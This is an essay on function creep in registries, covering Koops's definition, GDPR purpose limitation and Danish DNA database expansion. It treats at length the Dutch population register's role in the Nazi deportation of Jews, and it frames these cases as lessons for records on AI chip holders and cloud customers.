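# Function creep in safety registries: past cases of repressive reuse and what they predict for AI chip and cloud customer records

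## What function creep is and how a registry can change its use

Function creep is the spread of a system or its records to uses beyond the purpose that justified the system. For example, a city might install cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre. A few years later, the police might search the footage for stolen cars, and later still for people who went to a demonstration. The term appears mostly in writing on surveillance and technology law, usually as a criticism.

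Concerns about function creep are most serious for registries. A registry is a maintained list that ties an identifier (for a person, a firm or an object) to attributes such as an address, a religion or an owner. States keep registries to collect taxes, trace guns and contain epidemics, and most of the time they are used roughly as intended. Some were later used for policing, immigration enforcement or persecution, and it is disputed whether others were. Records of who holds advanced AI chips and who rents computing power now raise the same concern.

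### What separates creep from innovation

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does, not just how much it does, and imperceptible when each step looks like more of the same. It is contestable because a change of kind needs to be debated, and nobody has yet debated it.

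Systems often acquire new uses, and people see many of these uses as progress. Koops argues that people call an expansion creep rather than innovation when they are concerned both about the change itself and because the people responsible have not acknowledged it as a change that needs discussion.

A country might keep a register of private boats so that its coastguard can reach the owner when a boat goes missing. If the coastguard adds mobile numbers so it can call skippers before a storm, the register serves its original purpose better. But the coastguard might also start sending the harbour police a weekly list of boats that stayed out overnight, at first to avoid duplicate searches and later because the police have come to rely on it. The register would then be a tool for watching people, though no one had proposed that. If parliament had debated and approved the list, it would be just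 as intrusive, but on Koops's account the word "creep" would fit it less well.

The term "function creep" is therefore used to argue as well as to describe. Whoever uses it claims that what looks like a continuation is a change of direction, and demands a debate about that change. Koops places the idea among several older ones, including the ratchet effect (powers that expand easily and seldom shrink), policy spillover from one field into another, and the slippery slope.

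Koops's definition covers only imperceptible changes, so it excludes a junta that openly seizes a registry and uses it to hunt opponents. Other definitions are broader. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson 2026) defines the term as the unintended use of data for another purpose, and *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch report, also counts linking a system built for one function to a system with a different one. The broader sense suits the history of registries better because some of the worst reuse was entirely open, but Koops's test remains useful for reuse that happens quietly.

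To address creep, Koops recommends assessing the system regularly, discussing the effects of any drift, and either justifying the change or taking measures to make it more acceptable. Arif Kornweitz raises a sharper objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that this remedy treats creep as an exception in a system that its owners otherwise control, whereas designers build algorithmic systems to be open to new uses, and whoever holds power decides which use counts as the proper one.

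Kornweitz's main example involves no reuse. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the American data-analytics company Palantir to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme says Palantir had no access to the personal data. The danger to the workers came from a use that people could imagine, and a definition that requires an actual change in the system's activity misses it. Kornweitz's larger claim, that creep is the normal mode of any algorithmic system, is harder to establish from a handful of examples. It also fits a general tool such as face recognition better than a register whose purpose is set out in a statute, although anyone who wants to find people can use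 a list of names and addresses.

Some harmful changes also involve no new function. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes welfare systems that both support and control claimants, and in which the balance can shift towards control while the stated purpose stays the same. In the boat register example, the equivalent would be a coastguard that gradually puts less effort into rescue and more into fining owners for late paperwork.

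### The parts of a registry

Any registry has an identifier, attributes, an address, some means of updating and a set of access rules. In the boat register, the identifiers are the hull number and the owner's national identity number. The attributes include the boat's length and the owner's nationality, and the addresses are the boat's berth and the owner's home. Owners must renew their entry every year or pay a fine, which keeps the register current. The access rules allow the coastguard to search it during a rescue.

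Finding one known person takes an identifier and a current address. Finding every member of a group also takes a sorting attribute, meaning a field that identifies the group's members, such as religion, nationality or (for firms) parent company. An official can list every foreign boat owner in an afternoon if the registry has a nationality column, but otherwise has to guess from surnames or get nationality from another file.

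Information left out of one register is often easy to get from another file, because identifiers join records together. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lists names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify a person, and two files that share any of these can usually be matched. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) uses the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson's term "surveillant assemblage" for the composite portrait, designed by no single architect, that results when separate streams of data flow into shared infrastructure. Leaving religion out of a register therefore protects people only as long as no other file records it under the same identification number.

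How long a registry stays useful, or dangerous, depends on whether it is updated, because people move and an unmaintained address list loses value every year. Stale data does a different kind of harm. Lageson interviewed people in New Jersey and analysed the criminal records of 104 residents, as held by public agencies and private background-check companies, and found entries that were wrong, misleading or impossible for the person concerned to discover. Many interviewees gave up trying to correct them. When records pass to a new user, the errors go with them, and the new user may have no procedure for correcting them.

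Unlike the other parts of a registry, the access rules can change without any change to the entries. The health-record paper gives the example of American prescription-monitoring databases. They began as a tool for prescribers, but state laws later opened them to the police, and in many places they now work as databases for criminal investigation.

Who holds the records also matters. One body may store them all centrally, or they may stay with many holders or on users' own devices. The GDPR's definition of a filing system covers both arrangements, but central storage makes the whole list much easier to obtain, since one order or raid is enough.

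### Four routes to a new use

Records change use by one of four routes, or by several in turn. For the boat register they might look like this:

- An order under existing powers: a tax inspector uses a long-standing power to demand documents, and the coastguard hands over the names of everyone who owns a boat longer than twelve metres.
- A new law or agreement: parliament amends the boating act so that border police may search the register for foreign owners.
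- Capture by a new ruler: officers who have seized power in a coup take over the coastguard's offices and send soldiers to the owners of every boat moored near the frontier.
- A new collection built on the old one: the government requires all boat owners to declare their religion on a form, and uses the register to post the forms and to see who has not replied.

An order under existing powers is the least visible route, and may never become public unless the record-keeper objects or a court case exposes it. A new law is public, so opponents can fight it. Capture defeats legal safeguards because the captor now makes the law. People are then protected only by what the register never contained or what its keepers managed to destroy. In a new collection, even a register that lacks the attribute authorities want to sort people by can help them obtain it, because they can use it to see whom to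 ask and who is refusing to answer.

Function creep happens through people's actions, as *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) shows with the Danish police DNA database. Parliament set up the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had never come up in six years of debate, and the police could not register burglars. But the rules did let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could read the saliva on a cigarette butt. On the island of Bornholm, during what the local force called an epidemic of burglaries, officers collected butts and soft-drink bottles, stored the profiles, and compared them with blood samples from people they later charged. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 the database held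 more unidentified burglary profiles than all other profiles combined. In 2005, after the practice had spread, parliament changed the law so that the police could register burglars too.

Function creep in the same database also stalled. Seven European countries agreed at Prüm in Germany in 2005 to let their police forces search one another's DNA databases, and the scheme became EU law in 2008 with a deadline of August 2011. Some member states had no database. Others recorded different parts of the genome, so comparisons risked false matches, and much of the software could not communicate. Five years after the deadline, the Danish database was still not fully connected. The main obstacles were incompatible equipment and a lack of political majorities, and money and engineering eventually solve equipment problems.

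### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

The main legal answer to function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. Compatibility is a matter of judgement. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the articles, tell an organisation to consider:

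- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, including what people could reasonably expect
- the nature of the data
- the consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards in place for both uses

A storm warning to boat owners would pass easily. Handing their names to the tax office would struggle, unless some other rule allowed it.

Article 5 of the GDPR treats reusing personal data for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The European Commission has proposed widening this, so that research reuse would count as compatible without a separate assessment. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a European network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal also broadens the definition of research and could include commercial AI development. A 2026 text from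 the Presidency of the Council of the EU keeps the automatic compatibility but ties the definition of research to criteria such as independence and a contribution to the public interest.

The exceptions for crime and security go much further. The GDPR does not apply to national security, which lies outside EU law, or to police and prosecutors when they process data to deal with crime; a separate 2016 directive governs that processing. A record-keeper who spots a possible crime may report it and pass on the relevant data in individual cases, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. If a national or EU law provides for a new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, the record-keeper may go ahead even if the new purpose is incompatible with the original one.

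Article 23 allows the European Union or a member state to restrict people's rights under the regulation through a legislative measure. The permitted grounds include national security, defence, public security, the prosecution of crime, taxation, public health and any other "important objectives of general public interest". The measure must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Where relevant, it must also specify the categories of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. It need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear, precise and foreseeable.

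One recital covers bulk requests. Under it, authorities such as tax and customs offices should request data in writing, with reasons and only occasionally, and should not request an entire filing system or use requests to connect filing systems. Recitals guide interpretation and do not bind on their own, but this one describes fairly precisely the difference between investigating a person and reusing a registry.

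Of the four routes to a new use, purpose limitation works best against an official or company that drifts into one with no law behind it. It somewhat hinders orders made under existing powers, and it gives a court grounds to examine a new law. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, a 2026 article, proposes that judges consider the original legal basis, the nature of the new use, the authority for it, the limits on access and retention, the effect on rights, and the oversight. Purpose limitation does nothing against a ruler who has captured the state and its courts.

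### Why the question arises for AI

Proposals to track advanced AI chips, or to make cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a business to identify its customers and keep a record, assume that the record-keeper will use the records only for their original purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that this assumption can fail in a related system, an identity scheme for AI agents in China that lets an authority trace an agent to the person behind it through legal process. The paper concedes that an authority with a mandate for serious crime may extend its tracing to minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring legal process helps only while the list of acceptable legal instruments stays short. The paper argues that no protocol can fix this and instead proposes institutions that would make function creep detectable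 and reversible.

European data protection law would cover only part of the records on AI chip and cloud customers. The GDPR protects natural persons, and its recitals exclude data about companies, including their names and contact details. It would protect an individual who rents cloud computing, or an employee whom a firm names as its contact, but not the firm itself. A register of chip holders would consist largely of firms, and any limit on how their data is used would have to come from the law that creates the register, which the legislature could later amend.

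## The Dutch population register under German occupation

*Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) observes that historians who regard registration as an essential step in the persecution of Jews often cite the Netherlands. When Germany occupied the country in May 1940, every municipality kept a current record of who lived where. By the summer of 1942 German officials were using those addresses to summon Jews for deportation. The municipal cards did not show who was Jewish by the German definition, so the occupiers ordered people to declare it themselves, then used the old records to check the declarations and keep them up to date.

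### The register before the war

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Dutch municipalities enrolled their inhabitants about once every ten years and seldom added newcomers (Stadsarchief Delft, 2019). From 1 January 1850 they had to keep a continuous register. Clerks gave each household a double page. According to the International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources* (2018), they recorded each person's date and place of birth, sex, religion, occupation, marital status and position in the household. They also noted every later change in the household.

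Municipal clerks first used bound volumes, switched to loose family cards in the early twentieth century, and from 1938 kept a separate card for each person. They had to read a bound volume page by page, but could remove, mark, copy or sort individual cards. Residents had to report changes of address or marital status. Each municipality held its own cards under uniform rules, and the State Inspectorate of Population Registers supervised them all.

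Four years before the invasion, two officials described in a German statistical journal how this system would benefit the state. H. W. Methorst directed both the Central Statistical Office and the inspectorate, and Jacob Lentz was the inspector for the population register. Their article, *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936), pointed out that a census captures a population only at set moments, whereas a population register continuously tracks people's addresses, personal details and successive places of residence, and so allows investigations "that may be desirable for many purposes". It described the register as a collection of "paper people" who stand in for the real ones and give the authorities whatever information they want. Young's *Administration II* quotes a related line, that the data on each person could become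 so complete that one might speak of a "paper human".

Methorst and Lentz were arguing for better administration and statistics, but their description of the register set no limit on the questions officials might use it to answer. It is therefore hard to name a single original purpose that the Germans departed from after they became the authorities in 1940.

### A list the cards could not supply

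In July 1940 Schmidt, a commissioner in the German civil administration under Reich Commissioner Arthur Seyss-Inquart, spoke of registering all Jews by name. Officials in the province of Zeeland had started making lists in June, before anyone ordered them to.

The Germans first planned a *Judenprotokoll*, a separate register of every Jew in the country, which they would compile from the municipal registers without needing Jews to cooperate, and which mayors would have to maintain. Tammes reports that Lentz, by then head of the inspectorate, objected that the cards showed only whether someone belonged to the Portuguese or the Dutch Israelite religious community, whereas the Germans classified people by their number of Jewish grandparents. Tracing ancestry through the older registers would take years. Lentz also warned that the Security Police, who were to hold the list, lacked the expertise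 to keep it in order. The Germans gave up the plan and decided to make people register themselves.

This account calls for some caution because it rests on Lentz's own recollections, which are in the file that investigators kept on him during the post-war purge of civil servants. *Index card from the Jewish Council card file in Amsterdam*, a guide by Arolsen Archives, an archive on Nazi persecution, says instead that the Dutch authorities already had exact information on the religion of people's grandparents. Both may be partly right. Clerks had recorded religion for decades, so a grandparent's religion was probably listed in a closed volume in some town hall. But a clerk would have had to trace each family back two generations to find it, and could not sort the current cards by it.

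The religion field may have been enough for cruder purposes. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education site, Amsterdam officials planning a ghetto counted the city's residents of Jewish faith and marked the numbers on a map. Tammes, following the political scientist James Scott, traces the map to the compulsory registration instead.

Dutch civil servants also shaped the scheme while objecting to it. The historian Jacques Presser, whose own identity card bore the J that marked Jews, reconstructed the drafting in *Ondergang* (1965). The scheme went through at least nine drafts between August and November 1940. An early one would have required every Jew to fix a sign to the exact centre of the front door. In October Frederiks, the senior civil servant at the Interior Ministry, told the Germans that he and his colleagues opposed such measures on principle. He added that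 his ministry was already preparing an identity card, which the Germans could use for the same purpose.

In November one of his department heads asked why municipal offices should keep a separate list of Jews, when special tabs on the existing cards would show "at first glance" who was Jewish. The ministry also pressed for registration in writing, so that people would not have to appear in person. The Germans agreed, and Presser found a German document showing that they preferred this because it made less work for the offices. Presser considered these small concessions that satisfied Dutch officials without changing the core of the measure. In January 1941 Lentz wrote with satisfaction that a change he had argued for would greatly simplify the municipalities' work and save the state tens of thousands.

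### Decree 6/1941

Decree 6/1941, which Seyss-Inquart issued on 10 January 1941, required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the mayor within four weeks, or ten in Amsterdam. Under article 2, as translated in Lernen aus der Geschichte's *Regulation of the Reichskommissar concerning the obligatory registration* (1941), a grandparent who had ever belonged to a Jewish religious community automatically counted as fully Jewish. Officials could apply this supposedly racial category only through the grandparents' religious membership.

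The Germans used the definitions from an October 1940 decree on Jewish businesses:

- A person with three or four Jewish grandparents counted as a "full Jew", and so did someone with two who was married to a Jew or belonged to a Jewish congregation.
- Other people with two Jewish grandparents counted as "half-Jews".
- People with one counted as "quarter-Jews".

The registration form had twenty questions. *Register lists*, from the online Holocaust memorial Joods Monument, gives the main fields as names, date and place of birth, address, last residence in the Third Reich, nationality, religion, occupation, marital status and the answers used to decide a person's category. Registering cost one guilder, half of which went to the population register. Failure to register carried up to five years in prison, confiscation of property, or both.

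Almost everyone obeyed. According to Tammes, many people assumed that officials could easily find the information in government files or the congregations' registers, and that family, colleagues and neighbours knew who was Jewish anyway. Presser mentions pride, fear and ignorance of the danger, and adds that Jews had always lived in a well-run country where they already appeared on all sorts of cards. Because those cards were intact, resistance seemed pointless. Just after the Dutch surrender, a professor named Posthumus had offered to make the Amsterdam Jewish congregation's registry disappear, but met with a flat refusal.

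The old register therefore probably led some people to declare their Jewish ancestry before any clerk looked them up, because they believed the state already knew and saw little reason to stay silent. They were partly wrong, because the cards recorded membership of a congregation, but the card of someone who had left the faith, or whose parents had, might have shown no sign of Jewish ancestry. Presser describes a baptised 62-year-old ship's carpenter with four Jewish grandparents, a non-Jewish wife and seven baptised children. He still ended up with a J on his identity card, and wrote despairing letters about it to German offices.

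Municipalities sent the completed forms to the inspectorate in The Hague, where Lentz had rented a Hollerith machine to sort and count punched cards. By early May 1941, 555 of the 1,050 municipalities had sent forms, 483 had reported that no one had registered, and 12 had yet to answer. At least three town halls were late because they did not subscribe to the official gazette that printed the instructions, and at least seven others because they had not read it properly.

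On 27 August 1941 the register listed 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed 140,552 as Jews, 14,549 as half-Jews and 5,719 as quarter-Jews. An earlier estimate had put the total at between 200,000 and 250,000. Lentz thought the estimate was too high because it relied on vague figures and took too little account of an ageing community with few births.

### Marks and corrections

Each mayor had to check the form against the person's card in the municipal register, correct it where necessary and write the category on the card. A clerk then attached a metal clip to the top edge. The instructions specified a black tab with white lettering. EHRI's *Kartotheekkaart van de Rijksinspectie van de bevolkingsregisters* describes a surviving card from the inspectorate that belonged to a Utrecht professor named J. J. Cohen and has a blue clip with the letter J. The clips let a clerk pick out every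 Jewish resident in a drawer without reading the cards, using information the residents had supplied themselves.

The inspectorate also checked the mayors' work. It sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms, using a standard eleven-point checklist. The most common error was missing initials beside the date a person received the registration certificate. Lentz told 83 municipalities to add or correct the classification on one or more forms, and all quickly did so. Most of the errors were clerical, and Tammes found no municipality that had sabotaged or disrupted the registration. A German official, Stüler, reported in May 1941 that the municipalities and the inspectorate had worked loyally and with great effort.

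Officials could turn to existing records when someone's ancestry was in doubt. The Interior Ministry wrote to Lentz about people who had a legal guardian (Lernen aus der Geschichte, *Letter about the registration of "doubtful cases"*). A guardian who only suspected Jewish descent could pass on what he or she knew, and the mayor would then clarify the person's origins through the inspectorate or by other means. The decree also let German offices, the registration authority or the person concerned ask for a ruling. From March 1941, a German official named Calmeyer supervised this work.

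In March 1942 Lentz, on German instructions, asked mayors to search their registers for people who had failed to register. They were to look for cards that recorded membership of a Jewish congregation, for names that sounded Jewish, and for relatives of known Jews. This was the closest the occupiers came to the original plan of finding Jews through the old cards. Tammes could not establish how many mayors carried out the search or how many people they found. One surviving trace is a form that the municipality of Alkmaar sent in on 31 March 1942. There may have been few people left to find because self-registration had been so complete.

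### The identity card

Before the war, identity papers were optional in the Netherlands. From April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over had to have an identity card, and Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* dates the duty to carry it at all times to 1 January 1942. Lentz designed the card, which had a photograph, fingerprints and a unique number. According to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*, he made it harder to forge than the card of any other occupied country in Europe, and he set up a central registry that the police could use to check whether a card was genuine.

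In June 1941 Rauter, the commissioner in charge of security, asked for a J on Jews' identity cards. Frederiks passed the order to all mayors, who had to stamp the letter twice on the card in deep black ink and once on the receipt. Presser could not tell from the files who had first proposed the stamp, but Lentz had written in January that Jews' cards would carry a distinguishing mark. The stamp let any policeman in the street identify Jews, as the clips had let clerks do at the filing cabinet.

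Officials also stamped exemptions from deportation on these cards. Ernst Simon Oppenheim, a refugee from Germany training as a gardener at a Jewish youth farm in Gouda, received an identity card in October 1941 and an exemption stamp a year later. The Germans deported him to Auschwitz in March 1944, as Lernen aus der Geschichte's *Identity card of Ernst Simon Oppenheim, 1941* records.

### A copy for the deportation office

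By the autumn of 1941 the inspectorate kept a separate register of Jews after all, in its offices in The Hague. In a September 1941 report, Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended the register to all branches of the administration, police and judiciary. He pointed out that officials could log changes of address quickly because it was closely linked to the Dutch population register.

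Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that the inspectorate made two copies of the card index. One went to the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung (Central Office for Jewish Emigration), the German agency in Amsterdam that selected people for deportation. Twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, which the Germans had set up and controlled, helped produce this copy. Some months later the Zentralstelle used the register to draw up its deportation lists.

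The Security Police did not want to wait for the central register, and in January 1941 they began demanding lists of Jewish residents from the municipalities, province by province. Other German offices, including the currency police in Gelderland, made similar demands. Several offices therefore held records of Jewish residents well before the deportations began.

These lists went out of date as people moved, and officials learned of the moves from the municipal registers. In September 1940 the chief prosecutor in Arnhem had already asked mayors to report Jews' changes of address to the Security Police. In August 1941 the mayors in Friesland were asked to do so within 24 hours. From October 1941 Jews needed a German permit to move house, and mayors had to report anyone who had moved without one.

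The Security Police then ordered new lists from every province, starting with Noord-Holland and Zeeland in February 1942, probably to check addresses before forcing the Jews there to move to Amsterdam. Zuid-Holland followed in May and the other provinces in June. Mayors outside the first two provinces had to send the Zentralstelle five copies of an alphabetical list in German, with exact addresses. The deadline for the last group was 15 July 1942. The first trains left the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps in mid-July.

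Most Jews received a summons at their registered address or were taken from it by police. By 1944 the Germans had deported about 107,000 people, of whom they murdered about 102,000. How far the records explain the high death toll is disputed, because survival rates varied widely between municipalities that had registered people in the same way.

Senior Nazi officials also used the 1941 total at the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where they coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The minutes give a figure of 160,800 for the Netherlands, which included people with a single Jewish grandparent. This was a wider group than the Germans counted at home, and the conference decided not to deport people with only one Jewish grandparent for the time being.

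Lentz continued to see his work as a service. In October 1942, three months after deportations began, he thanked the Germans for their confidence and quoted the inspectorate's motto, "population bookkeeping is to serve". His request to resign the following year was refused, according to EHRI's catalogue entry *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*.

### The recount of mixed marriages

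Jews with a non-Jewish spouse could be exempt from deportation, so their number became important in the summer of 1942. The inspectorate had counted 18,886 "full Jews" in mixed marriages from the 1941 forms but did not trust the figure. The form asked about a Jewish spouse, so officials had to infer who had a non-Jewish one. Question 8c was whether the person had been married to a Jew on 9 May 1940, and question 8d was whether he or she had married one since. Officials knew that people often misunderstood these questions, and they doubted that a "no" to 8c meant the person had a non-Jewish spouse.

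On 12 September 1942 Lentz instructed mayors to take new declarations between 15 and 25 September from Jews who believed they were in a mixed marriage. People kept applying after the deadline. Some may have waited until they had to leave, since clerks noted on various declarations that the applicant had received a summons or that the partner was already in Westerbork. By the end of November about 9,500 people had made the declaration.

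The gap of more than 9,000 does not measure how many people the recount sent to their deaths. An unknown share of the 18,886 had misread the form and had never been in a mixed marriage. The exemption rules excluded others who had, including childless Jewish men with non-Jewish wives and people whose children counted as full Jews. In about twenty municipalities, people were still coming forward after November. Tammes nevertheless suggests that without the registration and the counts, the Germans might not have noticed that the first figure was too high, and thousands more Jews might have qualified for exemption.

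Errors in the New Jersey criminal records that Lageson studied hurt the people they concerned, whereas the Dutch error would have protected people. By correcting it, officials narrowed the group that could escape. The inspectorate might have left the number alone if it had cared less about good statistics.

### Attacks on the records

Forgers managed to imitate Lentz's card. Alice Cohn, a Jewish graphic artist who had fled Germany in 1936, forged cards for the Dutch resistance by using blank cards, swapping photographs and altering details, and saved hundreds of people. But the police could detect a forgery by comparing the card with the municipal register or the central file.

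On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group that made false identity cards went to the Amsterdam population register dressed as police officers. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* recounts that they overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured a flammable liquid over the papers and set explosives. Part of the building collapsed, but the fire completely destroyed only 15 per cent of the data. The disorder may have helped more than the fire, because the archive was out of use for a long time and civil servants in touch with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries. An informer betrayed the group, and the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers on 2 July.

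The inspectorate kept its central file in the Kleykamp building in The Hague. The file held the receipt for every identity card it had issued, with the holder's photograph and signature. A friendly town hall clerk could change a local card to match a forgery, but the receipt in The Hague still showed the original details. Resistance members in the Netherlands pressed for the file to be destroyed, but the Dutch government in London was slow to see the danger because it had too little information.

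Six British Mosquito bombers destroyed the building on the afternoon of 11 April 1944. The raid killed 59 employees, according to Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers*, while TracesOfWar's *Memorial Kleykamp Bombing* lists 61 casualties. Some of the dead had been secretly altering documents to frustrate police checks, but the people who asked for the raid had not known this. The bombs destroyed most of the original 1941 registration forms. Afterwards it was much easier to forge identity cards and look after people in hiding.

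Both attacks came late for the Jews on the lists. Croes cites research finding that organised resistance in the Netherlands took shape only around May 1943, by which time the Germans had already killed most of the Jews who would die. The attacks mainly helped people who had gone into hiding, among them Dutch men avoiding forced labour in Germany. Keeping the addresses from the Zentralstelle would have required destroying the records before it received its copy in October 1941, and even then the municipal registers could have supplied the addresses again.

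After the liberation the Dutch government destroyed much of what remained of the registration, and in April 1946 it told municipalities to send in the population cards marked with a J so that it could destroy those too. Most of the lists that mayors had drawn up for the Security Police and the currency police survived because many town halls had kept copies.

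## How much registration affected the number of victims

Of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Germans classed as Jews in 1941, only 27 per cent survived the occupation. About 60 per cent of the 66,000 Jews in Belgium survived, and about 75 per cent of the 320,000 in France. Croes, who gives these figures, calls the Dutch rate a mystery, because antisemitism was comparatively weak in the Netherlands. Many historians have attributed the low Dutch survival rate in large part to the country's population records.

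### The case for the register

Blom (1987) compared Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and considered causes involving the persecutors, the victims and the society around them. Several of these causes were unrelated to records. Committed Nazis ran the German administration of the Netherlands, whereas the army ran Belgium and occupied France. The Netherlands had little forest to hide in, and it bordered Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. But according to Croes, Blom put most weight on the thoroughness of the Dutch civil service, especially its nearly complete population records and hard-to-forge identity cards. Belgians and French people were more used to evading the state, and their governments kept less efficient records.

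The British historian Bob Moore described population registration as the main help that Dutch officials gave the Germans. Louis de Jong, who wrote a multi-volume history of the wartime Netherlands, counted the registration of Jews among the most disastrous measures of the occupation. The historians David Luebke and Sybil Milton went further and argued that raids, internment and deportation would have been impossible without registration, in both Germany and the occupied countries.

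Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, point instead to the German police, who controlled the Dutch deportations almost alone and relied on deception. The police handed out tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later withdrew them one by one. They also left Jewish men in Dutch labour camps, which gave the impression that these men would not be sent to Poland. In early October 1942 they seized the men together with their families, more than 12,000 people. In Belgium, by contrast, the police carried out violent raids, and the Jews who remained quickly went into hiding. Griffioen and Zeller do not list registration among the causes, although Tammes notes that their 2008 dissertation treated it as an important factor.

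### A comparison of 21 countries and areas

Tammes tested two predictions, drawn from the literature, about how registration affected the death toll across Europe. If registration was necessary for deporting and murdering Jews, the death toll should be low wherever nobody registered them. If it only helped, the toll should be higher where registration was complete than where it was partial or absent.

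He sorted 21 occupied or collaborating countries and areas into three categories, and took most of the death rates from the sociologist Helen Fein.

| Category | Registration of Jews | Percentage killed | Percentage on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before deportation or murder | 18 (Bulgaria) to 92 (Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece) | 59.4 |
| 2 | Late, or only in part | 50 (Romania) to 95 (Latvia) | 70.0 |
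| 3 | None | Under 10 in Denmark, 90 to 100 in the three others | 80.6 |

The line Tammes fitted to these points is percentage killed = 48.8 + 10.6 × category. On average, the percentage killed was higher where registration was less complete, and about 21 percentage points higher with no registration than with full registration. If registration had been necessary for the killing, or had even helped it, the line should slope the other way.

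The slope has a p-value of 0.196. If registration and death rates were unrelated, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about one time in five, and researchers usually look for less than one in twenty. The result is therefore no evidence that registration saved lives, but it does not show that registration was harmless either. Based on the p-value, the change in the death toll with each step down the table could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 27. A fall of 6 points per step would mean that areas with full registration had a toll about 12 points higher than areas with none.

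Tammes presented the comparison cautiously because other historians might dispute the categories and the death rates. The rates are more accurate where registration took place. Elsewhere, historians had to estimate them from pre-war figures, counts of survivors and German reports. Only four countries are in the group without registration, and Denmark's death rate contrasts sharply with those of the other three. The categories also hide differences in the quality of registration. They put Slovakia, which held a census in 1940, in the same category as Belgium, where clerks kept a card index of Jews up to date.

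More importantly, the Germans did not choose at random where to register people. In north-western Europe they moved cautiously and registered Jews before taking further measures. In the East they often shot people in or near their home towns and had little use for lists. Many of the countries without full registration were also more antisemitic, so more people were willing to point Jews out or kill them. The category numbers therefore partly reflect the region and the method of killing, and a line fitted to 21 points cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of registration.

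### Killing without lists

The killings by the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941, are the clearest evidence that murder did not require registration. Mass shootings by these units and their helpers killed most of the more than two million Jewish victims in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus. Fein believed that most of the people the units shot in north-eastern Europe had never appeared in a register.

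German troops held Riga from 1 July 1941. Between July and October, the occupiers arrested Jews and took them by lorry to Bikernieki, where they murdered 6,378 people. They registered the city's Jews only in September, to move them into a ghetto, so they probably relied on Latvian nationalists and local policemen to know whom to arrest. In Vilnius, the Germans asked the Jewish Council for a list of Jewish residents but never received one. The Jews went into the ghetto unregistered, and the Germans estimated their number from ration cards. Tammes concludes that the killers in the East could find their victims because Jews often lived close together and because local police and residents identified them.

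Denmark also had no registration, yet more than 90 per cent of its Jews survived. When the Germans began planning deportations in 1943, they tried to get the names from the Jewish community. On 31 August three men stole papers from the office of its chairman, a lawyer named Henriques, and on 17 September German soldiers raided the community's offices. They found little, because the board had moved its records to the public archives on 8 September. The plan to arrest the country's 8,000 Jews at the end of September then leaked. A rabbi, Marcus Melchior, warned his congregation and told them to spread the word, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

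The missing lists probably helped Danish Jews escape, but so did the leak and the short distance to a safe country. Almost all of them also lived in Copenhagen, where a warning could reach them quickly. Jews in Eastern Europe lived close together too, but there it made them easier to kill.

The same Bulgarian government registered Jews both at home and in the parts of Greece it occupied. In February 1943 it agreed with the Germans to deport 20,000 Jews from the occupied territories of Thrace and Macedonia. The Jews of Sofia faced deportation a few months later, but the course of the war and a change of government after King Boris III died prevented it. This difference in deportations accounts for much of the gap between the 18 per cent killed in Bulgaria and the 92 per cent killed in Kavala. One survivor from Thrace thought registration there had been unnecessary, since everyone knew who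 was Jewish.

### Towns with similar registers

Belgium is a better comparison for the Netherlands than Latvia or Bulgaria, because in both Belgium and the Netherlands the Germans deported people by train after registering them. Belgian municipalities kept a separate register of Jews, which anyone could consult at any time. All Belgian municipalities took part, as all Dutch ones did. Registration in Belgium was perhaps slightly less accurate, but Tammes does not think the difference was large enough to explain Belgium's much lower death rate.

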